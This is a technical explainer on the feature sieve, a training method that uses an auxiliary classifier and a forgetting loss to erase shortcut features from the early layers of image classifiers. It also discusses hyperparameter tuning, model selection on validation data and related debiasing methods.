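The feature sieve splits the network at a layer where the tests detected the shortcut but little of the core feature. The layers from the input up to that point are the lower layers, and the rest are the upper layers. Tiwari and Shenoy mostly use ResNet-18 and split it after the first, second or third stage. ResNet-18 has four stages of two blocks each, and each block is a pair of convolutional layers with a connection that skips past them.

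The auxiliary classifier takes the activations at the point where the network is divided as its input, just as the upper layers do. Tiwari and Shenoy build it from blocks like those of the main network, so it can extract more information than the linear readouts used in the earlier tests. It is used only during training, so the finished classifier consists of the lower and upper layers and takes no more computation to run than a network trained the standard way.

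### The training loop

For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $h$ be the activations at the division, $q$ the main network's class probabilities and $p$ the auxiliary classifier's. The cross-entropy between a target $t$ and a prediction $p$ is $\mathrm{CE}(t,p) = -\sum_i t_i \ln p_i$. When the target is a single correct class, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to that class. With $n$ classes, the method uses three losses:

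$$L_1 = \mathrm{CE}(y, q), \qquad L_2 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p), \qquad L_f = \mathrm{CE}(u, p), \qquad u = \left(\tfrac1n, \dots, \tfrac1n\right).$$

The main loss $L_1$ trains the network on its task. The identifying loss $L_2$ trains the auxiliary classifier to predict the label from $h$. The forgetting loss $L_f$ is lowest when the auxiliary classifier gives every class the same probability. The three losses have weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, respectively. A forgetting step follows every $F$ ordinary iterations. The loop below follows Tiwari and Shenoy's written description, which differs in important ways from their printed pseudocode.

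```
for k = 1 ... N:
    x, y = next batch
    h  = lower(x)
    L1 = CE(y, upper(h))
    L2 = CE(y, aux(stop_gradient(h)))
    update lower, upper and aux on  α1·L1 + α2·L2

    if k is a multiple of F:
        freeze upper and aux
        Lf = CE(uniform, aux(lower(x)))
        update lower on  α3·Lf
        unfreeze upper and aux
```

In the experiments on real photographs, the main network starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet. An untrained auxiliary classifier usually gives the classes fairly even probabilities, so forgetting has little effect until it has learned something.

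The next table shows which loss changes which part of the system.

| | Lower layers | Upper layers | Auxiliary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss, every iteration | Updates | Updates | No connection |
| Identifying loss, every iteration | Blocked | No connection | Updates |
| Forgetting loss, every $F$ iterations | Updates | No connection | Blocked |

The identifying loss changes only the auxiliary classifier, so under plain gradient descent $\alpha_2$ just multiplies that classifier's learning rate. Only the lower layers receive competing signals. The amount of forgetting in these layers depends on $\alpha_3$ relative to $\alpha_1$ and on the number of ordinary updates between forgetting steps.

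### Why the method blocks two gradients

A model with two numbers, $s$ and $a$, shows what goes wrong without the blocks. Suppose the lower layers of a Waterbirds network pass on only the background, as $h = s$ for water and $h = -s$ for land. The auxiliary classifier multiplies $h$ by $a$ to get the log-odds of "waterbird". With $s = 1$ and $a = 2.2$, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for a waterbird on water.

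The slope of the identifying loss with respect to $s$ is $-a(1 - 0.9) = -0.22$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so if this gradient reached the lower layers, it would raise $s$ and make the background easier to read. The slope of the forgetting loss is $a(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.88$, which lowers $s$. With 50 ordinary iterations per forgetting step and equal weights, the identifying gradients would total about 12 times the forgetting gradient, so the net effect would be to raise $s$. Tiwari and Shenoy give the same reason in general terms, saying that the auxiliary classifier should learn from features that are already available and should not create or reinforce them.

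Blocking the forgetting loss from updating the auxiliary classifier prevents a different failure. The slope of this loss with respect to $a$ is $s(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.4$, so without the block, training would also reduce $a$. At $a = 0$, the classifier gives even odds for every image and the forgetting loss is at its minimum, but $s$ may still be 1. The upper layers could then still use the background even though the auxiliary classifier no longer does. With $a$ fixed, the loss can fall only if the lower layers change.

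An implementation needs to both stop a gradient and freeze parameters. The gradient of the identifying loss must stop at $h$. The gradient of the forgetting loss must pass through the auxiliary classifier to reach the lower layers, without changing the classifier's parameters. The loop therefore runs the auxiliary classifier a second time in the forgetting step.

Freezing the upper layers matters in practice, even though the forgetting loss doesn't depend on them. When the current gradient is zero, an optimiser with momentum still moves parameters in the direction of earlier updates, and weight decay still shrinks them. In most software, the normalisation layers in a ResNet also update running averages of their inputs during a forward pass unless the programmer turns this off.

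The printed pseudocode has neither block. It computes all three losses, adds $\alpha_3 L_f$ to the total every $F$ iterations, and updates all the weights on the sum. Someone who implemented it literally would get a method that doesn't erase anything. On a forgetting iteration, the two auxiliary losses combine into a single cross-entropy:

$$\alpha_2 L_2 + \alpha_3 L_f = (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\,\mathrm{CE}(t, p), \qquad t = \frac{\alpha_2\, y + \alpha_3\, u}{\alpha_2+\alpha_3}.$$

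This is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a classifier towards slightly softened labels. With two classes and equal weights, the target is 75% for the correct class and 25% for the other. The lower layers would have to keep label information readable to meet that target, and the identifying loss would strengthen that information further on all other iterations.

The first version of the paper, from February 2023, is also easy to misread because Tiwari and Shenoy described the freezing but didn't mention that the identifying gradient stops at the division. They added that detail in the final version, which appeared in June.

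It is unclear whether forgetting is a separate update. The pseudocode combines it with an ordinary update, but Tiwari and Shenoy later described a separate forgetting iteration that leaves the upper layers unchanged. The loop above makes an ordinary update and then a separate forgetting update on the same batch. Since $F$ is in the tens in their experiments, the choice affects only a few percent of the updates, but anyone reproducing the published numbers should check their released code.

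### Working out the forgetting loss by hand

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this into the forgetting loss gives

$$L_f = -\frac1n\sum_i \ln p_i = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac1n\sum_i z_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L_f}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac1n.$$

So the gradient on each logit is the difference between the probability of that class and an even share. Take two classes and an output of (0.9, 0.1). The loss is

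$$L_f = -\tfrac12(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) = \tfrac12(0.105 + 2.303) = 1.204.$$

The loss reaches its minimum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, when the output is (0.5, 0.5). At an output of (0.9, 0.1), the gradient with respect to the logits is $(0.9-0.5,\ 0.1-0.5) = (0.4, -0.4)$, so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the second. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would move the output to about (0.80, 0.20) and reduce the loss to 0.92. In the actual method, the logits change only through updates to the lower layers' weights.

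BAR, the dataset of human actions, has six classes, so the even share is 1/6 and the minimum loss is $\ln 6 = 1.792$. Suppose the auxiliary classifier sees rocks and gives climbing 0.9 and each of the other five actions 0.02. Then

$$L_f = -\tfrac16(\ln 0.9 + 5\ln 0.02) = \tfrac16(0.105 + 19.560) = 3.278.$$

| Auxiliary output | Loss | Minimum | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
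| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.9, and five of 0.02 | 3.278 | 1.792 | 0.733, and five of −0.147 |
| Two of 0.45, and four of 0.025 | 2.725 | 1.792 | Two of 0.283, and four of −0.142 |

In the last row, the auxiliary classifier splits nearly all of its probability about evenly between two actions and gives almost none to the other four. The loss is still well above its minimum because evidence against a class is also label information. The lower layers have to stop encoding that evidence too.

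The forgetting loss $L_f$ doesn't depend on the true label. For a landbird in front of water, an auxiliary classifier that relies on the background might output 0.9 for waterbird. The identifying loss is then 2.303, compared with 0.105 for a waterbird in front of water, but the forgetting loss is 1.204 for both. Minimizing the forgetting loss therefore reduces the influence of the water whether it helps or misleads the classifier. Forgetting also doesn't need training examples in which the spurious feature conflicts with the label, and BAR has none.

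The procedure trains the lower layers to move the auxiliary classifier's output towards even odds, rather than rewarding them when the classifier is wrong. With two classes, a classifier that is always wrong provides as much information as one that is always right, because swapping its answers makes them all correct. A loss that rewards mistakes also has no lower limit, whereas the push towards even odds weakens as the output approaches the target and vanishes there. Gradient reversal, a related method covered later, does reward mistakes.

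The forgetting loss also has a large gradient where the label loss has a small one. At a margin of 4, the gradient of the label loss on the correct class's logit is only 0.018, which is the starvation effect described earlier. The gradient of the forgetting loss at the same margin is 0.482 in the opposite direction. Training can therefore weaken a feature that the network has learned well, provided the auxiliary classifier can detect it.

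When class sizes are unequal, the forgetting loss can keep changing the lower layers even after they hold no information about the label. The best a trained auxiliary classifier can do at that point is output the class frequencies. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set, so its output would be (0.77, 0.23) for every image. The forgetting loss would then be 0.86 instead of its minimum of 0.69, with a gradient of about 0.27 on each logit. The lower layers can reduce this loss by shifting their activations by the same amount for every image, and the auxiliary classifier will then learn to undo the shift. Drawing equal numbers from each class in every batch would avoid the problem, as would using the class frequencies as the target. Tiwari and Shenoy's loss uses the uniform target whatever the class sizes, including on CelebA, where only 15% of the training images show blond hair.

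### Why erasure has to repeat

Each forgetting step trains the lower layers against the auxiliary classifier with its current weights frozen, so the lower layers can minimize the forgetting loss without losing the shortcut. Suppose $h$ has two coordinates and the auxiliary classifier reads the background from the first. The lower layers could move the background to the second coordinate. This would make the frozen classifier's output uniform and minimize the forgetting loss, but the upper layers could still learn to read the background from there. Similarly, if the lower layers halve the strength of the shortcut, the auxiliary classifier can recover its old output by doubling its weight.

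Because of this, the auxiliary classifier resumes training after every forgetting step. Over the next $F$ iterations, it learns to use whatever label information it can still extract, and the next forgetting step targets that information. A low forgetting loss just after a step is therefore poor evidence of erasure. Better evidence is that the auxiliary classifier's accuracy stays near chance even after it has had time to retrain.

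The main network can also relearn the shortcut between forgetting steps, because the main loss trains the lower layers on images whose background nearly always matches the label. Part of its gradient therefore restores what the last step removed. Erasure can still work because it relieves gradient starvation. If forgetting lowers the main network's margin on a typical image from 4 to 1, the factor that multiplies every update rises from 0.018 to 0.27, about 15-fold. The larger updates strengthen both the shortcut and the core feature, but the next forgetting step weakens only features the auxiliary classifier can use, so the shortcut loses its gains while the core feature can keep them.

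Tiwari and Shenoy interleave identifying and erasing steps because the two can interfere with each other. If erasing steps are too frequent, the auxiliary classifier can't learn the remaining features between them, and its outputs are too close to uniform to produce much of a gradient, but if they are too rare, the main network relearns the shortcut between them. Tiwari and Shenoy use validation data to tune $F$, which sets how often erasing happens.

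### Why erasure need not destroy the task

In their 2024 account, Tiwari and Shenoy write that forgetting erases "all information that leads to nontrivial readouts" from the main network. If that meant all information about the label, the method would defeat itself. All the upper layers' input comes from $h$, since the connections that skip layers in a ResNet stay within a block and so never bypass the end of a stage. Let $h'$ be the activations of any later layer. Anything computed from $h$ adds no information to $h$, so by the rules for mutual information,

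$$I(Y;h) = I(Y;h,h') = I(Y;h') + I(Y;h\mid h') \ \ge\ I(Y;h').$$

By the data-processing inequality, if $I(Y;h)$ were zero, it would also be zero at every later layer and at the output, so the network could only guess. Adding more layers would not help it learn more complex predictive features, because their input would contain no label information.

This difficulty is resolved because forgetting removes only the information that the auxiliary classifier can read out, and a layer may contain much more. The XOR rule from earlier is an example. Suppose $h$ consists of three values, each +1 or −1. The label indicates whether the first two differ, and the third is a shortcut that always matches the label.

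| What $h$ contains | Total information about the label | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All three values | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The first two values only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A linear auxiliary classifier uses only the third value, since neither of the others predicts the label by itself. Perfect forgetting moves the network from the first row to the second. The auxiliary classifier then does no better than chance, but upper layers with at least one hidden layer can still compute whether the first two values differ, and standard training now pushes them to do so.

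If the auxiliary classifier has a hidden layer of its own, it too can learn the XOR rule once the shortcut is gone. Forgetting then acts on the first two values, and perfect forgetting ends in the last row. The measure of usable information from Xu and colleagues turns this into a general condition. Let $\mathcal V_{\text{aux}}$ be all the functions that the auxiliary classifier can represent and $\mathcal V_{\text{up}}$ all those that the upper layers can. Then

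$$\mathcal V_{\text{up}} \subseteq \mathcal V_{\text{aux}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I_{\mathcal V_{\text{up}}}(h\to Y) \le I_{\mathcal V_{\text{aux}}}(h\to Y),$$

because a larger set of predictors can only do better. If the auxiliary classifier can represent everything that the upper layers can, reducing its usable information to zero leaves the upper layers with none. The upper layers must therefore be able to extract something that the auxiliary classifier can't.

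Tiwari and Shenoy's settings don't always meet this condition. On ImageNet-9, tuning chose an auxiliary classifier of depth 4 at the end of the third stage. Only two blocks of the main network remain after that point, so the auxiliary classifier was at least as deep as the layers above it. Perfect forgetting could have severely reduced accuracy there, but the network still reached high accuracy.

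A likely explanation is that forgetting was far from perfect. The main loss updates the lower layers dozens of times between forgetting steps, and the auxiliary classifier has only that long to adapt. It may therefore find only the features it can learn quickly, not all those its size would allow it to learn. On this view, limited training time and limited capacity both protect the core feature. No one has shown this for the feature sieve, and Tiwari and Shenoy leave a theory of such methods to future work. They describe the overall effect as rebalancing the roles of different features, which is a more modest claim than erasure.

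The XOR example is also idealised because its two core values are useless separately, so a linear classifier gains nothing from either one. In bird images, parts of the core feature can be predictive by themselves. A long curved edge, for example, might be slightly more common in waterbirds, and an auxiliary classifier that can no longer use the water may use such edges instead. Forgetting would then weaken the edge features too, even though the upper layers need them to recognise the bill. This matters more in some layers than in others, which is why the probes for the core feature come before any erasure.

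Images that pair a digit with a photograph provide some direct evidence that the network can still do the task despite the erasure. With standard training, Tiwari and Shenoy could partly decode the photograph from the network's early layers, but less well from later ones. With the feature sieve, the digit became harder to decode from the early layers and the photograph became easier to decode from the later ones. The early layers had therefore kept enough information about the photograph for the later layers to use.

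### What the procedure assumes

Tiwari and Shenoy rely on two assumptions already mentioned. An early auxiliary classifier can find the shortcut only if simple features are available in early layers, and erasing the shortcut helps the core feature only if simple features hold back complex ones.

There is strong evidence that simple features keep networks from using complex ones. Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's AUC to 0.5, which is chance, but scrambling all 249 complex features left it at a perfect 1.0, so the network was using none of them.

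The evidence that simple features appear early is more mixed. Tiwari and Shenoy cite Hermann and Lampinen, who probed only upper layers. The early readouts on Waterbirds support the claim better, but gender on CelebA seems to be a late cue.

A network pretrained on ImageNet already contains many complex features before it is fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning may then mostly change which of these features the network relies on, so "making room" for new ones may be the wrong description of what forgetting does. The clearest demonstrations of simplicity bias, including those of Shah and colleagues, come from networks trained from random weights.

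Researchers often treat simple features, spurious features, features found in early layers and features learned early in training as if they were the same. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that their assumptions are a simplification and that the real relationships are probably much more complicated. If the core feature is the simple one, the procedure suppresses it. If the spurious feature takes many layers to compute, an early auxiliary classifier can miss it, and the forgetting loss then acts on whatever else predicts the label at that depth.

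The training loop cannot detect either mistake, because the forgetting loss depends only on the auxiliary classifier's probabilities, which look the same whether they come from the water or the bird. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore use error on validation data, rather than a fixed definition of "simple", to set the attachment point, the size of the auxiliary classifier and the strength of forgetting.

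## Choosing the layer, the strength and the validation data

The feature sieve has five settings to tune, which determine what features the auxiliary classifier can find and how strongly training erases them. Tiwari and Shenoy choose all five by validation accuracy.

### What each setting does

In ResNet-18, the auxiliary classifier can attach at the end of the first, second or third stage. A later position lets it detect features that take more computation, but forgetting then changes more of the network and leaves fewer blocks above to learn replacement features (six after the first stage, four after the second and two after the third). The classifier can't attach at the end of the fourth stage, so the sieve can't directly target a cue that the network computes mostly there, as seems to be the case for gender on CelebA.

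The auxiliary classifier can be one to nine blocks deep, while the whole main network has eight. A deeper classifier can detect harder features at the same position. This helps if a shallow one misses the shortcut, but hurts if the deeper one starts to detect the core feature. Adding depth can partly substitute for attaching the classifier to a later layer, because a deep classifier on an early layer can compute some of what the main network computes in later layers. But forgetting still changes only the layers below the attachment point.

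The identifying weight sets how fast the auxiliary classifier learns. If it is too low, the classifier learns little for the forgetting step to act on. The search draws this weight log-uniformly from 0.1 to 100, so a value between 0.1 and 1 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

The forgetting weight has the same range and sets the size of each erasing update. If the weight is low, the main loss can restore the shortcut before the next erasing update. If it is very high, a single update can flatten the auxiliary classifier's output by damaging the lower layers in general, including features the network needs.

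The forgetting interval ranges from 10 to 90 iterations in steps of 10. A longer interval gives the auxiliary classifier more time to learn but also lets the main network relearn more of the shortcut.

Tiwari and Shenoy fix the main weight at 10 to keep the search smaller. Their learning rate is 0.001, so under plain gradient descent the main loss has an effective learning rate of 0.01.

### The tuned values

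The next table gives the values that Tiwari and Shenoy's search selected. The last column divides the forgetting weight by the interval.

| Dataset | Attached after stage | Auxiliary depth | Main blocks above | Identifying weight | Forgetting weight | Interval | Forgetting weight per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 75 | 70 | 1.07 |
| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 0.30 |
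| BAR, shifted validation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 0.10 |
| BAR, in-distribution validation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.06 |

The forgetting weight per iteration is about 17 times as high on NICO as on ImageNet-9, and the selected positions include all three options. Values from one dataset are therefore a poor default for another. The table lists only the winning combinations, and others may have scored almost as well, so it doesn't show how much each setting matters.

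These are nominal weights, and the gradients they multiply can differ greatly in size. On NICO, which has ten classes, the forgetting gradient on the top class's logit is 0.8 when the auxiliary classifier gives that class a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when the probability is 0.2. A shallow classifier on the first stage may well make such weak predictions, and the weight of 75 may partly compensate for the small gradients that result.

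Comparisons with the main weight need the same caution, because a small forgetting weight can still have a considerable effect once the network classifies most images confidently. On BAR with in-distribution validation, the forgetting loss has a weight of 4.5 and is applied every 70 iterations, while the main loss has a weight of 10 and is applied at every iteration. Over 70 iterations, the forgetting weight is 0.6% of the summed main weight. With these weights, in the earlier two-class example where both classifiers have a margin of 4, the main loss contributes $10 \times 0.018 \times 70 \approx 12.6$ over the same interval, measured at the logits, and the forgetting loss contributes $4.5 \times 0.482 \approx 2.2$, or 17% as much.

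### The controllability experiment

Tiwari and Shenoy tested whether the choice of validation data controls which feature the network uses. They trained on Colored MNIST and CIFAR-MNIST, where an easy and a hard feature each predict the label perfectly. For each dataset, they made one validation set with the easy feature randomised and another with the hard feature randomised, and tuned all the settings separately on each. A network can score well on a validation set only by using the feature that still predicts the label there.

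They then measured test accuracy with one feature randomised at a time. The table shows each network's percentage accuracy using the remaining feature, where guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Feature that validation rewards | Sieve, from hard feature | Sieve, from easy feature | Standard training, from hard feature | Standard training, from easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit (hard) | 99.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 92.2 |
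| Colored MNIST | Colour (easy) | 52.4 | 99.6 | 49.2 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph (hard) | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 47.2 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 100 |

On Colored MNIST, the sieve reached 99.5% accuracy from the digit alone when the validation data favoured using the digit, compared with 57.0% for standard training tuned on the same data. When the validation data favoured using colour, the network used colour, even though the training images were the same.

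The result on CIFAR-MNIST is much weaker. When the validation data favored using the photograph, the sieve reached 62.4% accuracy from the photograph, compared with 58.1% for standard training. This gain of about four points is smaller than the sieve's standard deviation of 4.6. The sieve stopped the network from using the digit, since accuracy from the digit fell to 48.9%, but the network learned little to replace it. Shah and colleagues found that the photographs alone allow much higher accuracy.

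Removing the easy feature does not ensure that the network learns the hard one, and here the sieve only removed the easy one. Tiwari and Shenoy nevertheless conclude that their method can focus on the relevant feature "be it simple or complex". Their two rows with the easy feature as the target add little support, because standard training already relies on that feature. Those rows do show that tuning can leave the easy feature alone when it is the core feature.

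The experiment also depends on knowing the shortcut, because someone has to randomise the unwanted feature, either the colour or the digit, in the validation images. Tiwari and Shenoy compare this to having a small amount of vetted data when relabelling the whole training set is infeasible. That is a reasonable use of the method, but people then supply the knowledge of the shortcut through the validation set.

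### Can tuning do worse than standard training?

Tiwari and Shenoy argue that a tuned sieve will at least outperform standard training, because the search includes "the trivial solution of not-forgetting". If that were so, and $e_{\text{val}}(s)$ is the validation error with settings $s$, the selected settings $s^*$ would satisfy

$$e_{\text{val}}(s^*) = \min_{s} e_{\text{val}}(s) \le e_{\text{val}}(\text{no forgetting}).$$

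This shows only that the sieve does no worse, since the two sides can be equal, and it applies only to validation error. A network can do better on the validation images and worse in use, either because its validation score was partly luck or because the validation data differ from the data in use.

The listed ranges also exclude the trivial solution of no forgetting. The lowest forgetting weight is 0.1 and the longest interval is 90, so the weakest option amounts to 0.0011 per iteration. That is close to no forgetting, but a random search with a few dozen trials is unlikely to draw it. One extra run with the forgetting weight set to zero would fix this, and it can be kept if it performs best.

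Luck can substantially affect which settings score best because the groups that matter are small. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which about 133 are waterbirds on land. If a network's true accuracy on that group is 85%, its score on 133 images has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If 16 combinations of settings all had this true accuracy and independent errors, the best score among them would average about 90.5%. The real overestimate is smaller because every combination is scored on the same images, so their errors overlap.

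The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this kind of problem for other correction methods. On the Follicles dataset, the link between validation and test performance was fragile even with correct labels for the spurious feature. When the labels came from SpRAy, an automatic method for finding such features, model selection was no better than picking one at random. Minor changes to the settings of one correction method, RR-ClArC, changed its accuracy drastically. Group DRO and last-layer retraining suffered less, according to the study because they have fewer settings to search. The feature sieve has five settings, so it has the same risk.

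### Why in-distribution validation can reward the shortcut

In-distribution validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a network that stops using the shortcut can score lower on them. Suppose network A relies on the background and correctly classifies 99% of images where the bird and background match and 40% of those where they conflict, while network B relies on the bird and gets 93% and 85%. If 5% of the validation images conflict, A scores 96.1% and B scores 92.6%, so A would be selected by average accuracy. If half of them conflict, A scores 69.5% and B scores 89.0%.

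Let $\Delta_m$ be A's advantage on matching images and $\Delta_c$ be B's advantage on conflicting ones. Average accuracy favours B only when the share of conflicting images exceeds

$$c^* = \frac{\Delta_m}{\Delta_m + \Delta_c} = \frac{6}{6+45} \approx 12\%.$$

With no conflicting images at all, average accuracy favours B only if B is also better on matching images.

In Tiwari and Shenoy's experiments, the share of conflicting validation images was 100% for BAR with shifted validation, 10% for NICO, 0.9% for CelebA, and zero for ImageNet-9 and for BAR with in-distribution validation. The shifted BAR set is a 20% sample of the test images. For CelebA, they compensated for the small share by selecting on accuracy averaged over the groups, so that blond men counted as much as blond women. This requires gender labels for the validation images, although Tiwari and Shenoy state that none of their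 experiments used knowledge of which attributes are spurious.

On BAR, however, the sieve benefits from shifted validation data but doesn't depend on it. When the validation set was split off from the training data, and so contained no conflicting images, the sieve still scored 65.8% on the test set, compared with 35.3% for standard training. Shifted validation data raised the sieve's score to 72.1%.

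Tiwari and Shenoy don't explain why selection worked without conflicting images, but there are at least two plausible reasons. First, a network that uses both the background and the action may be more accurate even on familiar backgrounds, in which case selecting for ordinary validation accuracy would favor it. Their ImageNet-9 results fit this explanation, since the sieve also raised in-distribution accuracy there, though they report that accuracy on the same split they used for tuning. Second, every candidate in the search includes some forgetting, because the search range omits zero. If many candidates score almost equally well on easy validation data, selection is nearly arbitrary but still returns a network trained with the sieve.

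On BAR, tuning on in-distribution validation data selected a forgetting weight of 0.06 per iteration, and tuning on shifted data selected 0.10. This weakly suggests that in-distribution data favour weaker forgetting, but the difference could easily be chance, since there was only one selected combination for each kind of data and the two also differed in auxiliary depth.

### Selecting a model without group labels

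Most methods in this field still use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods and selects every model, even those trained without group labels, by worst-group validation accuracy. Without group labels for selection, the ranking of methods can reverse. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that on CelebA, many methods that infer the groups do worse than standard training when training is stopped based on average validation accuracy.

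Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, used more than 10,000 trained models to look for a better criterion. On six datasets, they compared several rules for choosing when to stop training with an oracle, which always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle.

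| Stopping rule | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class (for example, blond or non-blond people), so it needs only the ordinary class labels. Yang and colleagues call it surprisingly effective, though much of its advantage seems to come from unequal class sizes. They classify CelebA and CheXpert (a set of chest X-rays) as having class imbalance, and overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the smaller class. MetaShift, a cats-and-dogs dataset, is the only one of the six that they classify as having only a spurious correlation, and there choosing by worst-class accuracy does just 0.4 points better than choosing by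 overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy also can't help much on data like BAR's in-distribution split, because a network that relies on the background would get every class right.

Another approach is to guess the groups. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a deliberately limited network as a stand-in for the spurious feature. They train a network on the images without labels, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier on top. They then sort the validation images by true label $y$ and by this classifier's prediction $b$, and score a candidate $f$ by its accuracy in the worst cell:

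$$\text{score}(f) = \min_{y,\,b}\ \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on images with label } y \text{ and prediction } b.$$

A landbird that the limited network calls a waterbird probably has water behind it, so the cells where $y$ and $b$ differ should contain many conflicting examples. (For tasks with many classes, they average over the cells instead.)

The stand-in has to remain poor at the task. If it fits the training data fully, its predictions match the labels, so the cells for disagreements are nearly empty and the score becomes ordinary in-distribution accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions as the shortcut, the averaged score's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 when the stand-in came from label-free training and 0.69 when it was fully supervised.

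*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes a similar criterion. It uses a trained model to divide the validation set into environments with different group proportions, splits each by label, and selects the model with the highest worst-environment accuracy. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) assigns validation images to groups inferred from the training data and reweights them, on the grounds that in-distribution validation can fail to distinguish between models.

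For the feature sieve, the early readouts of Tiwari and colleagues could stand in for a validation set of conflicting examples, though none of these studies tested this. One could save a readout after one epoch of standard training and score every candidate setting on the images that the readout misclassifies. The readout should stay fixed throughout the search. The sieve's own auxiliary classifier would be unsuitable because forgetting changes it, and its errors then no longer help identify conflicting examples. The scores would be imprecise, since most of a readout's errors aren't conflicting examples.

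All of these criteria need some conflicting examples in the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a dataset without any, where each shape appears in only some of the colours during training and validation. Even correct group labels don't help with selection on this dataset. When each shape came in half of the colours, Group DRO reached 46.0% accuracy on all combinations and standard training reached 47.7%. Both scores are below 50%, the share of combinations seen in training. The method Tsirigotis and colleagues proposed reached 80.5%, which they attribute to its label-free pretraining.

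Results on Waterbirds can overstate how well selection works without group labels, because its validation set, unlike its training set, shows half of each type of bird on each background. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when selecting by average validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% with group labels, but limits its conclusion to validation data that resemble the test data. On CelebA, where the validation set has the same skew as the training set, selecting by overall accuracy reduces worst-group accuracy far more.

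Collecting a small shifted validation set therefore seems more worthwhile than devising a cleverer selection criterion, provided someone can identify the shortcut and find counterexamples. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) finds that when validation data are scarce, tuning on overall loss is often more reliable than tuning on worst-group scores, which are very noisy. For shortcuts, this advice is safe only if the validation data are shifted, because the average loss on in-distribution data favours models that rely on the shortcut, however many images are included.

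### The cost of the search

Position, depth and interval alone have 243 combinations. A full grid that also included four values for each of the two weights would take 3,888 training runs, so random search is more practical. Yang and colleagues gave each method 16 random trials and repeated the best settings with three random seeds. The same protocol with five seeds, the number Tiwari and Shenoy used, would take 21 runs per dataset.

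Each run also takes more computation than standard training. If a block of the auxiliary classifier takes about as much computation as one of the main network's eight blocks, a depth of two adds a quarter to the total and a depth of four adds half. The forgetting steps add only a few percent. Depths drawn from one to nine average five blocks, so the 16 trials take about as much computation as 26 standard runs, and the final five runs add the equivalent of another six to eight. The total is roughly 32 to 34 standard runs, and most of that computation is for tuning.

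Last-layer methods avoid this computation. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train one standard network, store its final features, and refit only the last layer with extra weight on examples that the network predicts poorly. Refitting often takes less than a minute, so trying many settings takes little longer than trying one. Their grid for Waterbirds has 165 combinations, which would take under three hours at a minute each. Tuning also needs few group labels. On Waterbirds, about five labelled validation images gave nearly the full gain.

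The sieve has no such shortcut, because every change of settings alters the features and requires a new run. Sixteen trials also cover its ranges thinly. Suppose good results require the right position, a depth within one block of the best and a forgetting weight within a factor of two of the best. A random draw meets all three conditions about 2% of the time, so 16 trials have only a 30% chance of including one that does. If linear probes have already identified the right position, the chance rises to 67% for the same compute. The probes need one standard training run, which can also serve as the no-forgetting baseline.

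## Other ways to suppress easily learned features

The feature sieve is one of several methods that find the features a network learns easily and make them harder to use. Some of the others also act on early layers, while the rest alter the images or train the network to differ from a second model. The methods identify easy features in different ways, so they can miss different shortcuts.

### Penalising what a single patch reveals

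The activations of an early convolutional layer form a grid, and each position depends only on a small patch of the image. A network can predict "waterbird" from a single patch of open water, whereas the outline of a bird extends over many patches. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference in a method called patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), which trains an early layer so that no single position predicts the label.

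Let $g$ be the lower layers, $f$ the upper layers and $h$ a small classifier that predicts the label from one position. With $P$ positions, the method solves two problems at once:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\ell\big(h(g(x)_j),y\big)\Big], \qquad \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\ell\big(h(g(x)_j),y\big)\Big].$$

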